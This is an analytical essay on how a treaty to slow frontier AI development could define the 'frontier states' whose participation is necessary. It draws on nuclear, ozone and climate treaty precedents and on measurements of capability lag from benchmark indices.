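# Defining a frontier state for membership in an AI restraint agreement

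## What a membership test has to decide

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to slow, cap or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No governments have signed one, but several researchers have drafted or sketched one, and they all face the early question of which states must take part for the limits to hold. A membership test identifies these states using something measurable, such as the number of AI chips in a country, and treats every state above a certain level as essential to the agreement.

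The question became practical in 2026. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his own company's development, as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI"), with a further exchange due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both steps from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree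 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

Little has followed from the summit. Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six US technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). These understandings do not limit the training of AI models or involve a third state.

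### What the agreement would limit

Most proposals target training, the stage at which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs take more than a trillion trillion (10^24). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict enough to rule out a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft's commentary places DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, near the state of the art in August 2025.

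Other designs are looser. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap that members raise in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Finke points out that even a low cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for that reason. Amodei's version of pacing would let training continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each system safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. Even a halt would allow ordinary use of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement under which laboratories would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models.

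The total number of operations measures the size of a run but not how quickly a state could complete it. Speed depends on computing power, which is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same power. The H100 is a widely used data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, and it performs up to 989 trillion operations per second at the precision the MIRI draft uses. At that rate, a single H100 would need about a billion seconds, or some 32 years, to reach the draft's ban at 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would need two years. The limit on cluster size therefore supports the ban by making a forbidden run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware.

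Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a state with no laboratory of its own can have a strong model on the day it is released. Possession of a good model is therefore weak evidence that a state could build one. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose parameters are public. Their draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

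### Why it need not start with every state

Large training runs need thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which are concentrated in a few places. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts capacity in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined. These figures are more than a year old, and capacity grows severalfold a year, but the unevenness matters more here than the totals. Most states could not soon break a limit on frontier training, whether or not they had signed an agreement.

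That argument concerns where to begin, and does not show that a small agreement would be enough permanently. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must eventually extend to every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, while a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would hold until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. Both figures are rough readings of 2025 trends. If they are even approximately right, two governments could start, and would then have a limited period to bring in the rest through shared benefits, pressure or sanctions.

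In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes of a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. An agreement needs fewer signatures than there are capable actors, because many of them are companies and one government can bind every company on its territory.

### Five things "membership" can mean

Much of the disagreement over who must join comes from using one word for several roles. The most basic role is to be bound, which means accepting the limits and preventing anyone in the state's jurisdiction from exceeding them. A state's ratification, its formal consent to be bound, may also be required for the treaty to enter into force. Treaties commonly take effect only once a specified group of states has ratified them, and drafters may specify that group by name, by number or by a shared property. A state whose ratification is required can keep the treaty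 from taking effect for all the others by not ratifying it.

A seat on the governing body is a separate matter, because those who hold one decide how the limits change, whom to inspect and what counts as a violation. In the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would have this power at first, each with a veto, although the limits would apply to every party.

A state can accept inspection without having any other role in the agreement. Taiwan is a useful example because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but its contested status makes an ordinary signature difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling Taiwan's participation on an arrangement that already works for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States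 and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would accept limits and inspectors without ratifying the agreement or voting on it.

The remaining role is to help enforce the limits against others by refusing to export AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, imposing sanctions or sharing intelligence. A country with no frontier laboratory would give up almost nothing under the limits, but it may still matter a great deal to enforcement if its firms supply equipment that nobody else can.

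An agreement directly needs certain states to observe the limits and open their facilities, and certain states to help with enforcement. Ratification clauses and council seats are ways to secure that cooperation, and drafters can use them more sparingly. The fact that a state is indispensable therefore does not by itself mean that it should have a veto.

### An existing definition, and its gaps

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint* contains the best-known attempt to name the relevant group, though its purpose is to urge middle-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. Abecassis and colleagues define "frontier AI states" as countries with the integrated capabilities to develop, deploy and keep advancing frontier models independently, and they define frontier models as systems at or near the state of the art in key capabilities. They apply the term "frontier AI states"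 to the United States and China. They use "AI bridge powers" for countries that have considerable talent, data and computing power but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone.

Unlike a ranking of models, the definition covers a state's ability to keep producing good systems as well as whether it has produced one. But it is incomplete as a rule for deciding which states may or must join. "At or near" has no numerical threshold, so a state six months behind the leader might pass or fail depending on who interprets it. The memo also does not list the key capabilities, so it is unclear whether a country strong in one field and weak in the rest would qualify.

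"Independently" is harder to interpret. A strict reading would exclude the United States, which relies on Taiwanese factories for its chips, while a loose one could admit a country that trains large models on imported hardware for as long as the supplier allows. A restraint agreement has to specify which reading applies, because the supplier may well be a member and may cut off the supply.

The definition also considers each state separately, while the memo argues that several states could reach the frontier together. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers work in, or come from, countries other than the United States and China, and there are European plans for five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. It is uncertain whether such a partnership would succeed. The memo is advocacy, and it concedes that keeping up would probably take far more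 money. But if a partnership could succeed, a group of states might be able to break an agreement even though no member could do so alone, and a test that looks only at individual countries would miss all of them.

Finally, the definition leaves out enforcement. It excludes a state that controls the supply of a vital machine but could never train a frontier model itself. That is reasonable in a memo about who can build AI, but it is a serious omission in a treaty meant to stop people building it.

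### Two ways to get the list wrong

A test can leave out a state that is able to break the agreement. In Finke's scenario, a country that was well behind and never signed acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins building facilities to house them. The chips put it on roughly equal terms with the leading members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so the members might have no more warning than that. The limits also help the outsider catch up, since they hold the leaders back.

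Such an omission could lead members to leave the agreement out of fear of the outsider, even before the outsider finishes developing anything. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw, under narrow conditions, when circumstances have changed fundamentally and unforeseeably. Finke thinks that a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely example of such a change.

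A list that is right at signing can also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^22, which is within reach of many more countries. Restrictions on research might slow the decline, but nobody has tried them at this scale.

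The opposite mistake is to require a state that the agreement could have managed without. Each required ratification makes delay more likely. If each required state has a 90% probability of ratifying within a year, independently of the others, the probability that the agreement takes effect on time is 81% with two required states and 35% with ten. The probability would actually fall less steeply, because governments watch one another and a joint decision by Washington and Beijing would surely move some of the rest. But a government that knows it is indispensable has a reason to hold out for concessions, which the calculation also ignores.

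Seats on the governing body carry the same danger after the agreement has begun. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical staff could tighten a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and any council member could block approval. Each new seat adds a government that could cause a needed change to lapse. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want few parties to have power over amendments, though they want as many as possible to accept the limits.

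Whether it is worse to wrongly omit a state or wrongly require one depends on how soon that state could build the restricted systems. If it could build them straight away, members would have no time to correct an omission, so requiring it is worth the risk of a veto. If it is several years behind, I expect wrongly requiring it to be the worse mistake. Members can invite an omitted state to join later and deny it chips in the meantime, provided they can act faster than it can build. Dropping a required state is harder because it means reopening a text that others have already accepted.

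### The necessary member

A necessary member is a state whose absence would let the agreement fail, either because it could build the restricted systems itself or because the others could not enforce the limits without it. A state is absent if it stays outside the limits or withholds help with enforcement, whether or not it has signed. Taiwan could therefore be a necessary member even under an arrangement that never calls it a party.

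A state's ability to build the restricted systems depends on conditions that the agreement would change. A country that buys all its AI chips abroad may look capable today but much less so after two years of export controls. Its existing chips would keep running, however, and Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A membership test should therefore assess what the state could do outside the agreement with its present stock of chips and without anything the members can withhold.

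Whether a country is necessary for enforcement depends on whether any other country could do the same job, and depends little on how good its models are. If only one country makes a machine that every advanced chip factory relies on, it can undo the members' export controls by selling to outsiders, whereas a country that makes one of several interchangeable components is useful to the members but not necessary. The same reasoning applies to a country whose territory holds chips or laboratories that inspectors would have to see.

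Nobody can observe directly whether an agreement would collapse without a particular state, so a usable test has to rely on something measurable. The five main candidates are how far the state's best model trails the leader, how much computation its developers have used in training, how many AI chips it holds, whether it hosts or owns a frontier laboratory, and whether it controls a step in making the chips. A state that passes one of these tests is a frontier state by that criterion, but it may not be a necessary member.

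## How earlier treaties named the states they could not do without

Negotiators of earlier treaties had to decide which states to wait for before an agreement took effect, and which to put in charge of it afterwards. At least one draft AI treaty leaves the first question open. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives members 120 days from entry into force to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, but none of its fifteen articles specifies when the treaty enters into force. Earlier negotiators settled these questions in several ways, some of which have worked much better than others.

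### A dated achievement

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The cut-off fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a device.

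Nuclear-weapon states have advantages under the treaty. They promise not to hand their weapons to others, while every other member promises not to make or acquire any and opens its civilian nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each nuclear-weapon state can also veto amendments. But the drafters used one test to decide which states counted as nuclear powers and a shorter list to decide whose consent was indispensable. The treaty needed ratification by the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states, and it took effect in 1970. France and China, the other two nuclear-weapon states, joined only in 1992.

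India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, but none of them can be a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX of the NPT unless the members amend the treaty. That rigidity is useful for the NPT because recognition would reward states for building nuclear weapons.

An AI agreement could copy the NPT's use of a cut-off date by defining a frontier state as one whose developers had, before a chosen date, completed a training run above a given number of FLOP or come within a given lag of the leading model. But a fixed date would work against the agreement. The NPT used its date to close a privileged group, while a restraint agreement has to bind whoever can build the restricted systems, including states that first become able to after the cut-off.

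An AI achievement is also less durable than a nuclear one. A bomb built to a 1966 design can still destroy a city, but a model that led the field two years ago may now be ordinary, and the state that produced it may have fallen far behind. An AI achievement is harder to establish, too, because training runs take place indoors and nearness to the frontier is a matter of degree, whereas a nuclear explosion is a definite event that foreign seismometers detect.

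### A closed list drawn from a proxy

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). Annex 2 lists the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in an IAEA table of countries with power or research reactors.

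The negotiators chose the neutral-looking formula with particular states in mind. According to *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, a commentary on the annexes hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, some governments insisted on ratification by all five nuclear-weapon states and by three "threshold" states (India, Israel and Pakistan). Others refused a list that looked arbitrary or that stopped at those eight. The reactor criterion gave the list a reasonable link to the treaty's subject. The date brought in Israel, one of the new members the conference had agreed to admit a day earlier. The requirement to have taken part in the session kept out Yugoslavia, whose seat was in dispute after the country broke up.

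This brought in many states. Bangladesh, Colombia, Peru, Viet Nam and Zaire, which changed its name about eight months after the treaty opened for signature, are on the list because they had research reactors. The breadth has been less of an obstacle than one might expect. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026), an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 35 of the 44 had ratified by November 2026. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons. A list confined to nuclear-armed states would therefore also have left the treaty blocked, because only the United Kingdom and France have ratifications in place.

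The treaty is not in force because all 44 named states must ratify it, and some have not. The US Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48 in 1999 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021), and the first Trump administration announced that it would not try again. Russia then revoked its own ratification to match the US position. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia did not have to give the six months' notice and statement of reasons that Article IX requires for withdrawal. The earlier calculation about required ratifications allowed for governments influencing one another, and here that influence has made agreement less likely.

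India had opposed the text from the start. It blocked consensus in Geneva, and when Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, India was one of three states to vote against it, while 158 voted in favour. India still stayed on the list of indispensable states. Critics had warned during the talks that the 44-state rule would endanger the treaty.

The members cannot easily fix the rule. Article VII permits amendments only once the treaty is in force, so they cannot shorten the list until every state on it has ratified. Even then, a single negative vote would defeat the change. Article XIV provides for conferences to speed up ratification, the fourteenth of which met in New York in 2025, but these conferences cannot remove a state from the list.

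Much of the treaty's verification system already operates, although the treaty has not taken effect. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the commission preparing for the treaty's entry into force, lists 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321, and the network has detected every North Korean test. However, the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, because that requires the votes of at least 30 members of an Executive Council that will not exist until the treaty takes effect. The lack of inspections matters more now than it used to. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. An inspection could help settle such an accusation.

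The AI counterpart would be a list of all states whose stocks of AI chips exceeded a certain size on a certain day. Such a list suits reactors better than chips, because reactors take years to build and stay where they are, and the IAEA was already publishing tables of them. Chips have no comparable official register. Finke cites a construction time of four months for the fastest frontier data centre, so a state could go from negligible to important before any parliament had voted on the agreement.

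Failing to enter into force would also weaken verification more for an AI treaty than it has for the CTBT. A seismometer can detect an explosion from another continent, but finding out what a cluster of chips is computing often requires access to the building, and a treaty that is not in force cannot compel a state to grant that access.

### A share of the regulated activity

To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits substances that damage the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the substances in 1986. It did not name any state whose ratification was required. States met both conditions in time for the negotiators' target date of 1 January 1989, according to a note to the treaty text on Qanoon.om, a website of Omani law.

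Under a rule of this type, only a large state can block the treaty alone. If the threshold is T per cent, the state's share must be greater than 100 − T per cent, which under Montreal's rule meant more than a third of world consumption. Smaller states can block the treaty once others have refused to join. If the states that refused have a combined share of r per cent, any remaining state with more than 100 − T − r per cent can block it.

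The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, shows how much difference r can make. Article 25, as reproduced in the United Nations treaty records, required 55 ratifications. The industrialised countries among them (Annex I parties) had to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At the outset, a state would have needed more than 45% of those emissions to block the protocol alone, and none had that much. The United States had 36.1% and Russia 17.4%, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*.

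Then the United States decided not to ratify. That left 63.9%, only 8.9 points more than the protocol needed, and Russia's share was almost twice that margin. Without Russia, the total would have reached only 46.5% even if all the other industrialised countries had ratified. The US decision therefore gave Russia a veto that it did not have under the rule as written.

Russia used its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol. The European Community ratified in May 2002 and Japan in June. In September, Russia's prime minister promised ratification "in the very near future". A year later, Vladimir Putin opened a climate conference in Moscow that had been planned as the first meeting of the protocol's members, but he gave no date for ratification. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, warned that the protocol would doom Russia to poverty. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think this hostility was most likely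 a tactic to get easier terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). At a summit in May 2004, Putin announced that the EU had made concessions in the WTO talks and that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November, and the protocol took effect ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

The protocol required very little of Russia. Its target was its 1990 level of emissions, and after the economic collapse of the 1990s it was 38% below that level by 1999, with surplus allowances that it could sell. Evidently, a government can hold out over a treaty that requires almost nothing of it if the other parties need its signature badly enough.

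The base year made the problem worse. Russia's weight was based on its 1990 emissions, although by 2003 it produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. China produced 16% by then but had no weight, because the 55% rule counted only Annex I countries.

Computing power is the obvious measure for AI. In the Oxford Martin blueprint's capacity figures for October 2025, the United States has about 78% of the combined total for China and the G7. US ratification alone would therefore satisfy a two-thirds rule copied from Montreal, and China could stay out. An 85% threshold would make both the United States and China indispensable without naming either, while the other six G7 members could all stay out. These figures omit the rest of the world, but they show that a few percentage points could determine which states must ratify. Drafters would also have to choose between shares from a base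 year, which become outdated, as Russia's did, and current shares, which a state can raise by buying chips.

Damage to the ozone layer or the climate adds up across countries, so a treaty that covers 90% of the activity deals with roughly 90% of the harm. But the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, so as the world total grows, a shrinking share can be enough for a forbidden training run. Meeting a share threshold can therefore show that the main developers have joined, but not that the chips left outside are too few to matter.

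### What a minimum does to the incentive to join

Economists call a condition like Montreal's or Kyoto's a minimum-participation clause. They have studied it mainly in environmental treaties, where each country would like the others to bear the cost. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), starts from the premise that no world government can force states to comply, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to join and stay.

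Suppose that ten identical countries can each make a cut that costs the country 4 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. A country that acts alone loses 3, but if all ten acted, each would gain 6. Now suppose the treaty has a clause that keeps it from binding anyone until five countries have ratified. Once four have ratified, a fifth gets nothing by staying out and 5 − 4 = 1 by joining, so it joins. A sixth has no reason to join, because it already gets a benefit of 5 without making the cut, and joining would leave it with 6 − 4 = 2.

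If the minimum were ten, every country would be decisive, but the threat to abandon the treaty if one refused would be hard to believe. The other nine could still gain 9 − 4 = 5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause, and the country that refused would count on that. With a minimum of five, the threat is believable because the remaining four would gain nothing by carrying on.

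Clauses work better when countries want to join as long as enough others do. Barrett explains the Montreal Protocol mainly by its restrictions on trade in the controlled substances with non-members. Once the countries that made up most of the market had joined, staying out became expensive. The AI equivalent would be for members to refuse to supply chips to non-members.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), by Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice, models a treaty with a minimum participation clause. Countries first choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. In the model, the minimum holds together a partial coalition. Even countries that do not intend to sign can favour the clause, because it gets more of the others to cut emissions.

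These results apply only partly to AI, because one outsider may be able to undo everybody else's restraint, which is not true of emissions. This makes the clause more credible for a necessary member than in the ten-country example, because the others have little to gain by going ahead without that state, so they can credibly threaten to drop the agreement. If a state is useful but not necessary, the others would still gain by going ahead without it, so the threat is not credible, and making its ratification a condition invites the kind of bargaining that delayed Kyoto.

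The motive for staying out also differs. A country outside a climate treaty saves money and still benefits from other countries' cuts, whereas a country outside an AI agreement may hope to take the lead while its rivals are restrained. Such a country would gladly support a participation minimum low enough for the agreement to bind its rivals without it.

### Seats for the most advanced

The IAEA uses technological advancement to help decide who sits on its Board of Governors, not whose consent brings an agreement into force. Each year the outgoing Board designates some members of the next one from the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". An older text of the rule, in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), provides for nine such seats, and there are now ten. Further seats go to the most advanced member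 in each region not represented among those ten, and the agency's General Conference elects the rest of the Board.

Source materials are chiefly uranium and thorium before enrichment, so a country's mines can help it qualify. An AI council could likewise reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI, including in the production of AI chips and chipmaking machines, which would give a seat to a supplier with no frontier laboratory. Such a supplier could do more than a uranium producer to obstruct the agreement, with or without a seat, because many countries mine uranium but a single country may control a step in chipmaking.

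A ranking never goes out of date and needs no threshold, but somebody has to judge which states are most advanced. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt in place of South Africa, which had a more developed nuclear industry and large uranium output but was isolated over apartheid. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) records that the Board was considering proposals to change the rule twenty years later, and VCDNP's *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) follows the argument to the 2025 General Conference. A ranking also fills every seat, however large the gaps between states. Ten seats for the states most advanced in AI would go to ten states even if only two of them could train a frontier model.

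The IAEA Statute used a different formula for entry into force. It required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency could start without any one of the five, so none had much to gain by holding out. An AI agreement could use the same formula for states that can substitute for one another, such as several suppliers of the same component. The formula would not be safe for a state able to build the restricted systems itself, because another country's ratification would not restrain that state.

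## Capability lag behind the leading model

Capability lag, the most direct of the five tests, is based on what a state's developers have already built. It is the time between the leading model reaching a level of capability and the state's best model reaching it, so a state with a six-month lag has roughly the capability the leader had six months ago. To use this test, drafters need a score that puts all models on one scale, a rule for converting scores into months, and a cut-off.

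### From test results to one score

The usual score for model capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for AI models. A single benchmark eventually stops distinguishing the best models because they all get nearly everything right.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

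expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. ARC-AGI is better for separating models close to its difficulty, but it is little use for comparing models far above or below it.

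Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results. Capabilities and difficulties enter the formula only as differences, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use the model's maker, release date or training compute.

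Scores can change after publication. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, had 144.6 points in one edition of Epoch's data and 146.5 in a later one. Epoch has also replaced the statistical method behind the index (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A treaty that uses these scores would have to specify which edition applies.

### From scores to months

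To measure how far China trails the United States, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and looks back for the last day on which the leading US model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. If B(t) is the follower's best score on day t and F(s) is the leader's best on an earlier day s, then

lag on day t = t − (the last day s on which F(s) ≤ B(t) + 1)

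Epoch repeats this for every day and averages the results.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the rule works. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in data Epoch AI published with a later study. The best US model's score had stayed within a point of that level until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag on Kimi's release day was therefore about five months, and it would keep growing by a day each day until a better Chinese model appeared.

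Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. Epoch AI dates the fourteen-month lag to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in those years came from the United States.

The look-back rule gives the follower a shorter lag than the plain definition does. GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded that more than eight months later, which is the lag under the plain definition. The look-back rule gives five months because the US frontier barely moved between August and November. Drafters could defend either figure, but if the cut-off were six months, their choice would determine whether China is a frontier state.

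Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The newer study uses a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the older closed model in at least 5% of random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

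The gap in points also suggests the longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress.

More recent figures seem to conflict. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, because a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. GPT-5.5, for example, scores only about 5% higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, but OpenAI released it more than eight months later. A percentage gap also depends on where the scale's zero is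 set, which makes it a poor basis for a legal test.

Moonshot released its flagship model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). These results put K3 close to the frontier, though benchmarks selected by a developer are likely to favor its own model.

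Over the longer term, estimated rates of progress favour the leader. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models gain 13.3 ECI points a year, while Epoch estimates 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. If both rates held, the gap would widen by 3.3 points each year, adding two or three months to the lag.

### Other countries

The evidence is thin outside the United States and China. The table uses Epoch's look-back rule for countries where the scores in Epoch's two studies allow it. For the others, it lists a well-known domestic model family, which may not be the country's best.

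| State | Home-grown model | ECI score (90% interval) | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), if Google DeepMind counts as British | 156.6 (154.4–164.9) | None at release; otherwise not established |
| France | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | 134.9 (124.9–136.5) | 8 months at release; current lag not established |
| UAE | Falcon-40B (May 2023) | 103.5 (100.1–108.6) | Score too old to use |
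| South Korea | EXAONE (LG) | – | Not established |
| Japan | PLaMo (Preferred Networks) | – | Not established |
| India | Sarvam AI's models | – | Not established |
| Russia | GigaChat (Sber) | – | Not established |

The British result depends entirely on whether the laboratory that develops Gemini counts as British. Epoch labels Gemini models as both American and British in the study of China, but as only American in the study of open-weight models.

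The French figure is rough. The US frontier passed Mistral Medium 3's level in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini, eight months before Mistral released its model. But the lag would be under five months if the model's true level were at the top of its interval, and about a year or more if it were at the bottom. The figure also describes France in May 2025, and Mistral has had a year and a half since then to improve.

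The UAE's Falcon-40B scored 22 points lower than GPT-4, which was released two months earlier. By this measure, the UAE was far behind in 2023, but the result doesn't establish its current position.

Neither of Epoch's studies estimates a lag for South Korea, Japan, India or Russia, but the lack of an estimate is not evidence that these countries are far behind. An agreement's technical staff could easily estimate each country's lag by running a few benchmarks on its best model, provided the developer gave them access.

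### Cut-offs of six, twelve and twenty-four months

A six-month cut-off would be risky because China's average lag is seven months, just outside it. China's status would also depend on when models were released. On Epoch's scores, China met the cut-off on 20 April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 came out, and would have missed it four weeks later if no better Chinese model had appeared, although its laboratories had not changed. The UK would meet the cut-off if Gemini counted as British. France did not meet it with its May 2025 model.

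Under a twelve-month limit, China qualifies comfortably, except around the point in 2024 when its lag peaked at fourteen months. France qualified when Mistral Medium 3 came out, but that model alone would have kept it within the limit only until September 2025.

China has stayed within twenty-four months of the leading model throughout the period Epoch studied. France's May 2025 model would have qualified until September 2026, and any higher-scoring successor would extend that. It is unknown whether this cut-off would also include South Korea, Japan, India, Russia or the UAE. The standard is very loose, since two years at 14 points a year is 28 points, about the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

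Twelve months looks the most defensible of the three, preferably averaged over a year so that one release does not change a state's status. Even then, it would show only that China belongs on the list, which nobody disputes. Most of the difficult cases would remain undecided until somebody measures them.

### How far to trust a lag

Kimi K2.6's score has a 90% interval from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the top of that range would have put the model level with the leading American models at the time, and one at the bottom would have put it more than eight months behind. The real uncertainty about the lag is smaller, because errors in the benchmarks affect the models on both sides of the comparison. Even so, the index is not precise enough for a rule that depends on a difference of a month or two.

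Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI warns that these models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because their developers tune them harder for public tests. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, one ECI point equals about 26 days of progress, so public tests that overstate a model's score by 4 points would hide more than three months of its lag. A treaty body could keep its own private tests, though it would have to replace questions as they leaked.

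Laboratories also hold back their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* in December that Anthropic has an internal model that scores 186.3 on the company's own index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. The difference equals five or six months if a point on that index represents as much time as a point on Epoch's, which is uncertain. A follower's lag behind the true frontier could then be almost twice the published figure.

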